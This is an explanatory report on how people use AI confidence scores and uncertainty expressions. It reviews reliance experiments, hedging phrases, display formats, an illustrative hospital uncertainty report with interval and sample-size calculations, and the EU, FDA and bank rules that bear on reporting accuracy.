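A bank's software can apply a confidence threshold automatically, but a doctor or lawyer often reads a model's answer and its confidence, then decides whether to accept the answer. Even a well-calibrated score then helps only if the reader trusts high-confidence answers more than low-confidence ones.

Suppose a doctor would get 80% of System A's 1,000 questions right on her own. If she follows every answer from the system, she gets 900 right. If she follows only the 800 answers with a confidence of at least 0.95 and works out the other 200 herself, she gets 780 and 160 right, for a total of 940. If she picks the 200 to work out herself at random, she gets about 880. System B shows a confidence of at least 0.96 for every answer, so she would have little reason to doubt any of them and would probably follow them all, getting 900 right.

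### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means following a system when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting its answer when it is right. Reducing one can increase the other. For example, a warning on every answer would make a doctor follow fewer wrong answers but also reject more correct ones. The outcome to measure is therefore the accuracy of the person and the system together, or their total loss if some errors are worse than others.

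Most research on language models focuses on over-reliance, but *Knowing When to Pass*, a study of risky decisions, describes a tendency to under-use AI recommendations when outcomes are uncertain.

Some reliance on wrong answers is unavoidable. When the doctor gets 940 questions right, she still follows 20 wrong answers, because their confidence is as high as that of correct answers. A fair assessment compares her with the best she could have done with the information she had. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) applies this kind of benchmark to an earlier experiment. People who made their own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation were about as accurate as people who saw it first, but they did better relative to the benchmark. Deciding first did not necessarily help them recognize when the AI was more likely to be right than they were.

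### What readers infer from an explanation

Chatbots usually give an explanation with no confidence score, so readers have to judge reliability from the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people do this. The 301 participants read how GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or a GPT-4o model answered exam or trivia questions, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

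The models' explanations conveyed little of the information in their token probabilities about which answers were doubtful. Confidence taken from the token probabilities had an error-detection AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, while the estimates of participants who read the models' ordinary explanations had an AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.60. The participants were also overconfident in the answers to exam questions.

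In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded. Participants trusted answers more when the explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with one-sentence explanations such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]".

The researchers then simulated a system whose wording matches its confidence. They kept only the responses where a participant had seen "not sure" for a low-confidence answer, "somewhat sure" for a medium one or "sure" for a high one. In this subset, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

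However, the participants' own answers to the exam questions did not become more accurate. Most participants lacked specialist knowledge, so they had no better answer to give when they doubted the model. Across the exam experiments, participants who rejected the model's answer were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A warning is more likely to improve a decision if the reader has relevant knowledge, another source or someone to ask.

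### One phrase, several probabilities

Words such as "probably" are easy to read, but a model and its readers may use them differently. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) gives an average probability for each phrase that GPT-4o used on a set of science questions. "I'm sure" and "pretty sure" both averaged 1.00, but "I'm pretty sure" averaged only 0.74. "Almost certain" averaged 0.68, slightly below "I think" at 0.71, although readers would expect it to express more confidence. Some phrases may have been rare, which would make their averages unreliable.

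*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer introduced by different phrases. The rate was 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's", 88% for "I'm sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". With 25 participants in each experiment, the 52% figure has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Even so, these readers treated "I'm pretty sure" as much weaker than "I'm sure", as GPT-4o did. But these rates don't show what probability readers attach to each phrase.

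In the comparison of 80 models by Tao and colleagues, a second language model converted the hedging words into numbers. A doctor might assign the same words different probabilities, so the good results for hedging words don't show that they are well calibrated for human readers.

### Does expressing doubt help?

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test with 404 people in the United States. Each participant answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could search the web. Three groups also saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot, collected in July 2023, of which four were right and four wrong. One group saw the answers with no expression of doubt. In the other two groups, half of the answers began with doubt, phrased in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") and in a general form for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems…").

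| Group | Accuracy on all questions | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI without doubt | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI with general doubt | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| AI with first-person doubt | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |

When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, it raised participants' accuracy by about 9 percentage points compared with the same answers without doubt. General expressions of doubt produced a smaller improvement that was not statistically significant. Most of the gain came from questions the AI got wrong, although participants still did worse on those questions than people who had no AI.

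The AI reduced overall accuracy here partly because half of its answers were wrong by design. If participants behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, the results in the table imply that they would be about 83% accurate when the AI expressed no doubt, compared with 77% without the AI.

Kim and colleagues placed the expressions of doubt at random, so the doubt gave no information about which answers were wrong. It probably helped by making people more careful in general. In the first-person group, participants were right on 43.6% of the questions where the AI was wrong but expressed no doubt, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw doubt. Participants in both groups that saw doubt also reported using the AI's answer less often when it came with doubt.

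General caution has drawbacks. First-person expressions of doubt reduced people's willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. If a model is right 90% of the time and expresses doubt about a random half of its answers, most of the answers people check as a result would be correct. Basing expressions of doubt on a good confidence score should direct their checking better, but this experiment did not test that.

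### Overall accuracy or confidence in the case at hand?

A vendor may tell a hospital that its system is 80% accurate. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared this kind of overall accuracy figure with information about individual cases. The 272 participants, members of the US public, judged whether each of 40 people earned more than $80,000 a year. One group worked alone, and the other four saw predictions from a random forest, a conventional machine-learning model that was right on 32 of the 40 cases.

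| What participants saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% |
| Prediction and confidence in this case | 82.5% |
| Prediction and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the two groups with information about individual cases did significantly better than people without AI. Telling participants that the model was 80% accurate made them follow it more often, but that figure, like System D's constant confidence of 0.90, could not show which predictions to reject. The gains were also small. Participants shown case confidence got an average of 33 cases right, one more than if they had followed every prediction.

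To find the accuracy on similar people, Behzad and colleagues trained a second model on the random forest's mistakes and used it to sort people into groups. Participants then saw how often the random forest was right within the relevant group.

Both kinds of case information could mislead participants. The researchers chose the eight wrong predictions so that the information gave a useful warning for four and false reassurance for the other four. The next table shows how each kind changed the odds that participants would follow a wrong prediction, compared with seeing the prediction alone.

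| Added information | When it gave a warning | When it gave false reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in this case | 39% lower | 2.8 times as high |
| Accuracy on similar people | 45% lower | 1.9 times as high |

Participants therefore responded to the confidence they were shown, so its quality mattered. A confidently wrong prediction did more damage when participants could see the confidence.

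*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons for doctors from what appears to be the same study, since the number of participants, the five conditions and most of the authors match. It reports that showing people the AI's performance on similar past cases improved their decisions, while showing its overall accuracy did not, and that the information on similar cases was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident.

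The 2025 results support the first part of that conclusion better than the second. Showing ordinary case confidence produced a slightly higher score than showing accuracy on similar people. When the AI was wrong but confident, information about similar people made participants more likely to follow the AI than the prediction alone did. This information did less harm in those cases than displayed confidence, but the difference was not statistically significant. The participants were not doctors, and they learned after every decision whether they had been right, which seldom happens in a clinic.

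### Choosing a format

For the drug vial, a system could express its uncertainty in several ways.

| Format | What the user might see | What the user still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 100 mg (80%) | Decide whether 80% is enough |
| Phrase | It is probably 100 mg | Interpret "probably", then decide whether it is enough |
| Highlighting | The full calculation, with the doubtful step marked | Check the marked step without assuming the rest is right |
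| Set of answers | 100 mg or 4 mg | Choose between them |
| Referral | No answer, and a pharmacist takes over | Wait for the pharmacist |

Numbers are more precise than phrases, but Kim and colleagues cite evidence that even experts often misinterpret numbers, while many people find phrases more intuitive. Showing both, as in "probably (80%)", would at least remove the phrase's ambiguity.

Highlighting uncertain passages is most useful in long answers such as discharge summaries, where a single overall confidence score doesn't show the doctor which parts to check. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compares uncertainty attached to single words, components of the reasoning and the entire response. Marking components fits how a doctor would check a summary, since a single word may not make a claim that can be verified. But readers may assume that unmarked text has been verified, so false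 statements the system fails to mark could become harder to notice.

A set of answers shows the doctor what else to consider, but it adds little if it nearly always contains only one option, as it did for Llama-3.1-70B on medical exam questions. A doctor might then take that option as certain, even though it can be wrong.

### The case for human-centred testing

Many researchers justify confidence scores as a way to help users decide when to trust a model, but few test whether users decide better. In *From Calibration to Collaboration*, Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 40 uncertainty methods for language models and the 22 benchmarks used in at least two of the papers behind them. They judged that only 6 of the benchmarks were meaningfully connected to a task people would bring to a model, and that none involved serious consequences. Fifteen of the 22 were multiple-choice,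 and only one deliberately included questions with more than one defensible answer.

These are the researchers' own judgments, and their sample came from earlier surveys, so it leaves out most of the medical and legal tests in the previous sections. But newer tests also rarely include a person who makes the final decision.

Devic and colleagues also argue that better calibration does not guarantee better decisions. They cite a 2022 experiment in which people performed better with uncalibrated advice than with calibrated advice. One possible reason is that people give advice too little weight, and exaggerated confidence can lead them to weight it more appropriately. Exaggerating confidence would be risky in a medical product, because a doctor who took the number at face value would trust the advice too much.

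A more basic problem is that calibration doesn't account for what the reader already knows. Suppose a model reports a confidence of 0.80 for each of 100 diagnoses, and 80 are right. A doctor who has examined the patients agrees with 60 of the diagnoses, of which 58 are right, and doubts the other 40, of which 22 are right. The model is perfectly calibrated, but only 55% of the diagnoses she doubts are right. If she set aside her doubts because of the 0.80, she would be trusting the model too much.

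The researchers propose comparing three groups: people given advice and a measure of its uncertainty, people given advice alone, and people given no advice. Kim and colleagues and Behzad and colleagues both used this design in their experiments. Trials with doctors often make a different comparison. For example, *Better Together* (Mitchell, 2025), a hospital's announcement of a randomized trial, reports that physicians with access to a language model performed better on several patient care tasks than physicians without it. That comparison can't show whether a confidence score would have improved their decisions further.

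Devic and colleagues consider the objections that simple benchmarks prepare for more realistic tests and that studies with people would slow research down. They reply that a field can spend years optimizing the wrong measure, and that a poor system can do more harm by losing people's trust than a study would have done. Their example is a widely used sepsis detection tool that performed poorly in hospitals, where staff came to distrust it.

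### Does automatic routing avoid the problem?

If software releases answers above a confidence threshold and refers the rest to a person, nobody needs to interpret the score. Devic and colleagues accept that measures such as ECE and the Brier score may already be useful for this kind of selective prediction, and limit their criticism to methods meant to help users decide. This is a good defence of the usual measures for released answers, since a hospital can calculate net benefit without knowing how doctors interpret "80%".

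A threshold is easier to change than a person's habits. Kosuke Imai, who studied an algorithm used in cash bail decisions, made a similar point when he said it was "a lot easier" to fix an algorithm than a human (Harvard Gazette, 2024).

But how well routing works still depends on how reviewers respond to the answers they are sent, and the earlier calculations mostly assumed that they catch every error. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who saw a wrong AI answer that expressed doubt in the first person answered correctly 52.0% of the time, compared with 64.7% for people who saw no AI answer. When the AI was right, people who saw its answer were correct 89.2% of the time, compared with 77.9% for those who didn't.

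A hospital therefore has to decide whether to show reviewers the answer the system withheld. The next table applies those four percentages to System A's two lowest groups, which go to review at a threshold of 0.90.

| Referred answers | Share wrong | Reviewer accuracy with the answer visible | Reviewer accuracy with the answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 with confidence 0.70 | 30% | 78% | 74% |
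| 50 with confidence 0.30 | 70% | 63% | 69% |

On these figures, reviewers do better without the model's answer once more than about 47% of the referred answers are wrong. The estimates are imprecise, and the threshold would be different for doctors because these participants were lay people. A hospital could find its own threshold by hiding the model's answer in a random half of referred cases and comparing reviewers' accuracy with and without it.

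## What would a usable uncertainty report contain, and what do the rules require?

After deciding what to show its reviewers, a hospital still needs a written rule on who may act on System A's answers. A confidence of 0.95 means that an estimated 95% of such answers match a reference. A nurse can't tell from that number whether she may follow the answer at once or who should check it first, so the hospital needs six more facts.

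| Fact | What it settles | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Which questions staff may ask | Vendor and hospital |
| Population | Whether the test cases resemble the hospital's patients | Hospital |
| Costs | How many reviews a released error is worth | Hospital, after asking doctors and patients |
| Threshold | Which answers staff may use without a review | Hospital, from the costs |
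| Review capacity | How many answers a person can check | Hospital |
| Responsibility | Who handles withheld answers and who can switch the system off | Hospital |

The vendor can supply only part of this, so it can't write the rule alone.

The review rule has to cover what happens when the queue is full, which is easy to overlook. At a threshold of 0.90, System A sends 200 of every 1,000 answers to review. If the pharmacists have time for only 150, the other 50 go unreviewed. If ward staff use those 50 anyway, and all of them have a confidence of 0.70, about 15 will be wrong, and the number of errors that reach the wards will rise from 20 to 35.

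### A one-page report for System A

This invented page uses the same 1,000 test answers as before and adds details that a real hospital would have to collect. Ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Use | Questions from ward staff about side effects and drug interactions; dose questions go straight to a pharmacist |
| Patients | Adults and children on general wards, not intensive care |
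| Version | The model, prompt and drug database in use on 1 September 2026 |
| Test | A random 1,000 of the questions staff asked from March to August |
| Discrimination | Error-detection AUROC of 0.883 (0.84 to 0.93) |
| Threshold | 0.90, because a released error is as bad as 10 reviews |
| Coverage | 80% (77% to 82%) |
| Error rate among released answers | 2.5% (1.6% to 3.8%) |
| The same for adults | 14 of 680, or 2.1% (1.2% to 3.4%) |
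| The same for children | 6 of 120, or 5.0% (2.3% to 10.5%) |
| Net benefit | 0.60; it would be 0.70 if an error were as bad as 5 reviews and 0.40 if it were as bad as 20 |
| Labels | Two pharmacists marked each answer without seeing its confidence, and a third settled disagreements |
| Withheld answers | The on-call pharmacist replies within 30 minutes; if the queue is full, staff use the printed formulary |
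| Responsible person | Chief pharmacist |
| The figures lapse if | The model, prompt or database changes; another ward starts using the system; fewer than 75% or more than 85% of answers pass the threshold; or a monthly check of 200 released answers finds 10 or more wrong |

The page also needs a reliability table, so that staff can see what each confidence value has meant in practice.

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy |
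|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 500 | 495 | 99% (97.7% to 99.6%) |
| 0.95 | 300 | 285 | 95% (92% to 97%) |
| 0.70 | 150 | 105 | 70% (62% to 77%) |
| 0.30 | 50 | 15 | 30% (19% to 44%) |

The intervals for rates use Wilson's formula, which remains reasonable when errors are few. For an observed rate p in n answers, with z = 1.96, the limits are

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

The intervals matter most for the children. With these costs, releasing a group of answers is worse than reviewing them if more than 10% are wrong. The observed error rate of 5% is well below that, but the interval's upper limit of 10.5% is slightly above it. The hospital could collect more children's questions before releasing these answers, or have a pharmacist check them all in the meantime.

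Disputed labels add uncertainty that the intervals leave out. Suppose the two pharmacists disagreed about 12 of the 800 released answers, and the third ruled that 5 of the 12 were wrong. With a more lenient or stricter judge, the total number of errors could range from 15 to 27, which is an error rate of 1.9% to 3.4% before accounting for sampling error.

### How many answers does a low error claim need?

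A vendor that claims an error rate below 1% needs 299 released answers without a single error. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the chance of n error-free answers in a row would be 0.99ⁿ. To make the claim with 95% confidence, the vendor has to get that chance below 5%:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1

Rounding up gives 299. As a shortcut, when a test finds no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n.

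A single error raises the requirement considerably.

| Errors found | Answers needed to claim a rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

The vendor has to fix the number of answers in advance. If it keeps adding answers until the result looks good enough, the confidence is no longer 95%.

Systems with true error rates below 1% often fail the 299-answer test. One with a rate of 0.5% has a 22% chance of answering all 299 without an error, and one with a rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance. A vendor whose system has an error rate only slightly below 1% therefore needs a much larger test.

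System A could not support the claim even at a stricter threshold. Its most confident group has 5 errors in 500 answers, an observed error rate of 1%, with an upper limit of about 2.1% at 95% confidence.

All 299 must be released answers to the kind of question the claim covers. Only 120 of System A's 1,000 test answers were released answers about children, so a random sample would need about 2,500 questions to yield 299 such answers. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, which they would not be if all 299 questions were about the same drug.

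### Advice from clinical prediction research

Medical statisticians have long worked with models that predict whether a patient has or will develop a disease. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) assessed 32 performance measures for such models. They recommend that every report include AUROC, a smoothed calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit over a range of thresholds, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for people with and without the disease. System A's page presents the same kinds of information in tables. In its AUROC and reliability table, the predicted outcome is a wrong answer rather than a disease.

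The worked example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use it to choose between advanced and conservative surgery. In a test on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, its outcome AUROC was 0.91 (0.89 to 0.93). Its probabilities were too low, since 23% more women had malignant tumours than the model predicted.

A 10% threshold is commonly recommended for advanced surgery, which implies that the benefit of operating on a malignant tumour is 9 times the harm of an unnecessary operation. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%. Using the model with a 10% threshold would have sent 578 women to advanced surgery, including 414 of the 434 with malignant tumours.

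The model's net benefit was 0.44, compared with 0.43 for giving all the women advanced surgery. It would have spared 296 women an unnecessary advanced operation and missed 20 malignant tumours. With one missed tumour weighted the same as nine unnecessary operations, the 20 misses cancel out 180 of the 296 operations avoided. The AUROC of 0.91 does not show how small the model's advantage is at this threshold.

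The example also shows how accuracy can mislead. When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX, every strictly proper score improved, but accuracy and F1 at the 10% threshold became markedly worse. F1 combines the share of malignant tumours caught with the share of flagged tumours that are malignant. Neither measure accounts for a missed malignancy being 9 times as bad as a false alarm, so both fell when the recalibrated model produced more false alarms.

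The researchers also reject AUPRC and partial AUROC. They argue that both mix ranking with usefulness, and that a minimum sensitivity such as 90% is not based on the consequences of mistakes. This is a fair objection to using partial AUROC to make the final decision about whether to use a system. A hospital that knows those consequences should calculate net benefit instead, although partial AUROC can still help compare rankings before they are known.

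Early advice on sample size was to have at least 100 to 200 people in the smaller outcome group. System A's test has 100 wrong answers, which is the bottom of that range.

### A checklist for language model studies

Older reporting guidelines assume that a model gives the same output for the same input. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, which concerns radiology, points out that a language model may give different outputs. The model's training data is also so broad that it may include the test questions.

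TRIPOD-LLM, published in 2025, adapts the main checklist for clinical prediction models to language models. *Extension of the Consolidated Criteria for Reporting Qualitative Research Guideline* lists it among the guidelines for studies that develop or evaluate language models. TRIPOD-LLM specifies what researchers should report but sets no minimum performance, so a study of a badly calibrated model can comply fully.

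Reviews that checked for this kind of reporting found large gaps. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied the checklist to studies of kidney medicine. Many left out details of their prompts and data, and few discussed how a clinic would use the model. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* reviewed eight chatbot studies. None reported its prompts in full, and only one cited TRIPOD-LLM, though some may predate the guideline.

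Omitting the prompt from a report is an especially serious problem for confidence scores, because an answer's token probability depends on the text before it. A hospital can't reuse a published threshold without knowing the prompt used to set it.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on systems it classifies as high-risk, mostly by their purpose. These include systems for emergency patient triage, credit scoring of individuals, and helping judges research the law, as well as medical devices that need an outside assessment. Fraud detection is exempt from the credit category, and a law firm's own research tool appears to fall outside the high-risk list.

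Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose language model is not high-risk in itself. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) distinguishes Article 15, which covers high-risk systems, from Article 55, which covers general-purpose models. But if a company builds a triage service on such a model, Articles 13 and 15 apply to the service. A hospital that uses a general chatbot for a high-risk purpose may take on the duties of a provider, the Act's term for whoever supplies the system.

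Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and has providers declare the accuracy metrics in the instructions for use. It gives no figure. The European Commission's *Article 13* page has the current text on what those instructions must contain:

- "the level of accuracy, including its metrics", and foreseeable circumstances that may affect it
- "when appropriate, its performance regarding specific persons or groups of persons"
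- where applicable, information that helps the organization using the system to interpret its output
- the measures for human oversight

System A's page would cover most of this, but a much weaker page might also pass. Neither article mentions calibration, a confidence threshold or a margin of error. System B's provider could report the same 90% accuracy and AUROC of 0.883 as System A's provider, despite System B's poor calibration. The duty to help users interpret the output is the best argument against such a page, since a hospital can't use System B's confidence values properly without knowing that they are too high. How authorities will apply that duty is still unclear.

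These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as triage and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It cites late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. A system on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but providers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

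Generative systems can be high-risk under the same law, which lists "generative AI systems, including AI systems based on general-purpose AI models" among the types of high-risk system that assessment bodies may apply to examine.

### US rules for medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is its final guidance on which decision support tools do not count. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the document, lists the four conditions that Congress set. The software must

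1. not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces
2. work with medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines
3. give recommendations to health professionals
4. let those professionals review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software

Unlike the statute, the guidance is not binding. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, noted that the 6 January version of the guidance, which the FDA replaced on 29 January, does not specifically mention artificial intelligence. The four conditions apply to a language model as they do to any other software.

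MedGemma would fail the first condition if a company sold it for diagnosis from chest X-rays. A consumer service such as ChatGPT Health can't meet the third because its users are patients, so its status depends on its intended purpose and the FDA's other policies. System A might qualify because it answers health professionals' questions from text.

FDA oversight also depends on how urgent the prediction is. The FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against a program that predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems from facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure, if it meets the other conditions. If the same program predicts the risk for the next 24 hours, it remains under FDA oversight. A language model that decides who needs an ambulance would probably be closer to the 24-hour case.

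A confidence score alone does not meet the fourth condition. A score of 0.95 doesn't explain why System A made a recommendation, so a doctor who follows the recommendation because of the score has not reviewed its basis. A vendor that tells doctors they don't need to read the reasoning above a certain threshold may therefore cause its product to count as a device. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that vendors trying to meet this condition state the intended use, the patients, the inputs, and how the developer built and validated the algorithm. The first rows of System A's page contain much of that information.

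In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance for AI software that counts as a medical device. The draft asks manufacturers to test performance in relevant subgroups and to plan how they will monitor performance after release.

### Bank supervision in the US and UK

The main US guidance for banks, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), excludes generative and agentic AI in a footnote because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It still covers other AI models. The Federal Reserve issued the guidance with two other bank regulators in April, replacing guidance from 2011. The new guidance has no enforceable standards and is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

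The footnote doesn't give banks permission to skip testing. Under it, banks are to use their own risk management to decide what controls such tools need, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reads it to mean that the general expectations for bank governance still apply to these tools. The regulators plan to ask for public comments on banks' use of generative AI. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

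Two tools that do the same job could fall on different sides of the footnote's boundary. A bank could use a language model that writes "fraud" or "not fraud", or a decision model that only returns a probability for each option. The first is generative, but the second may not be, and the guidance doesn't define "generative".

Much of the guidance would suit a language model anyway. The Federal Reserve describes outcomes analysis, in which a bank compares a model's outputs with what later happened and considers recalibration if the gap is too large. Banks should also assess risks that could affect several models at once, such as shared data or assumptions. System F has a similar problem, since its errors occur together when a lender changes its form. A bank may not receive the code or training data for a vendor's model, but the guidance still treats validation as important.

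The UK has no such exclusion. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, brought in its own model-risk principles in May 2024 for banks with permission to use internal models for their capital requirements. The definition of a model covers qualitative as well as quantitative outputs, so it can include a language model that drafts a credit assessment. The principles call for validation and continuing monitoring but, like the US guidance, let each bank decide what error rate is acceptable.

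### What developers publish

A hospital that buys access to a general-purpose model will usually start from the developer's figures. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 included a reliability diagram for a set of multiple-choice exam questions, with an ECE of 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after. The diagram used token probabilities for the answer options, so it does not apply to a confidence level the model writes in a chat.

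OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 gives accuracy and error rates on SimpleQA's short factual questions, so a reader can work out how often each model declined to answer.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Error rate among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% |

The newer model was slightly less accurate than o4-mini but made about a third as many errors, because it declined to answer far more often. More than half of the answers it did give were still wrong. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, the newer model scores −4 per 100 questions and o4-mini scores −51, while declining every question would score 0. SimpleQA's questions were chosen because models found them difficult, so error rates would probably be lower in ordinary use.

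The table shows only one balance between answering and declining for each model, chosen by the developer. A hospital that will accept at most 5% errors can't use the table to work out how many questions the model would still answer at that limit. To do so, the hospital needs a confidence value and a correctness label for each answer, preferably for questions its own staff have asked.
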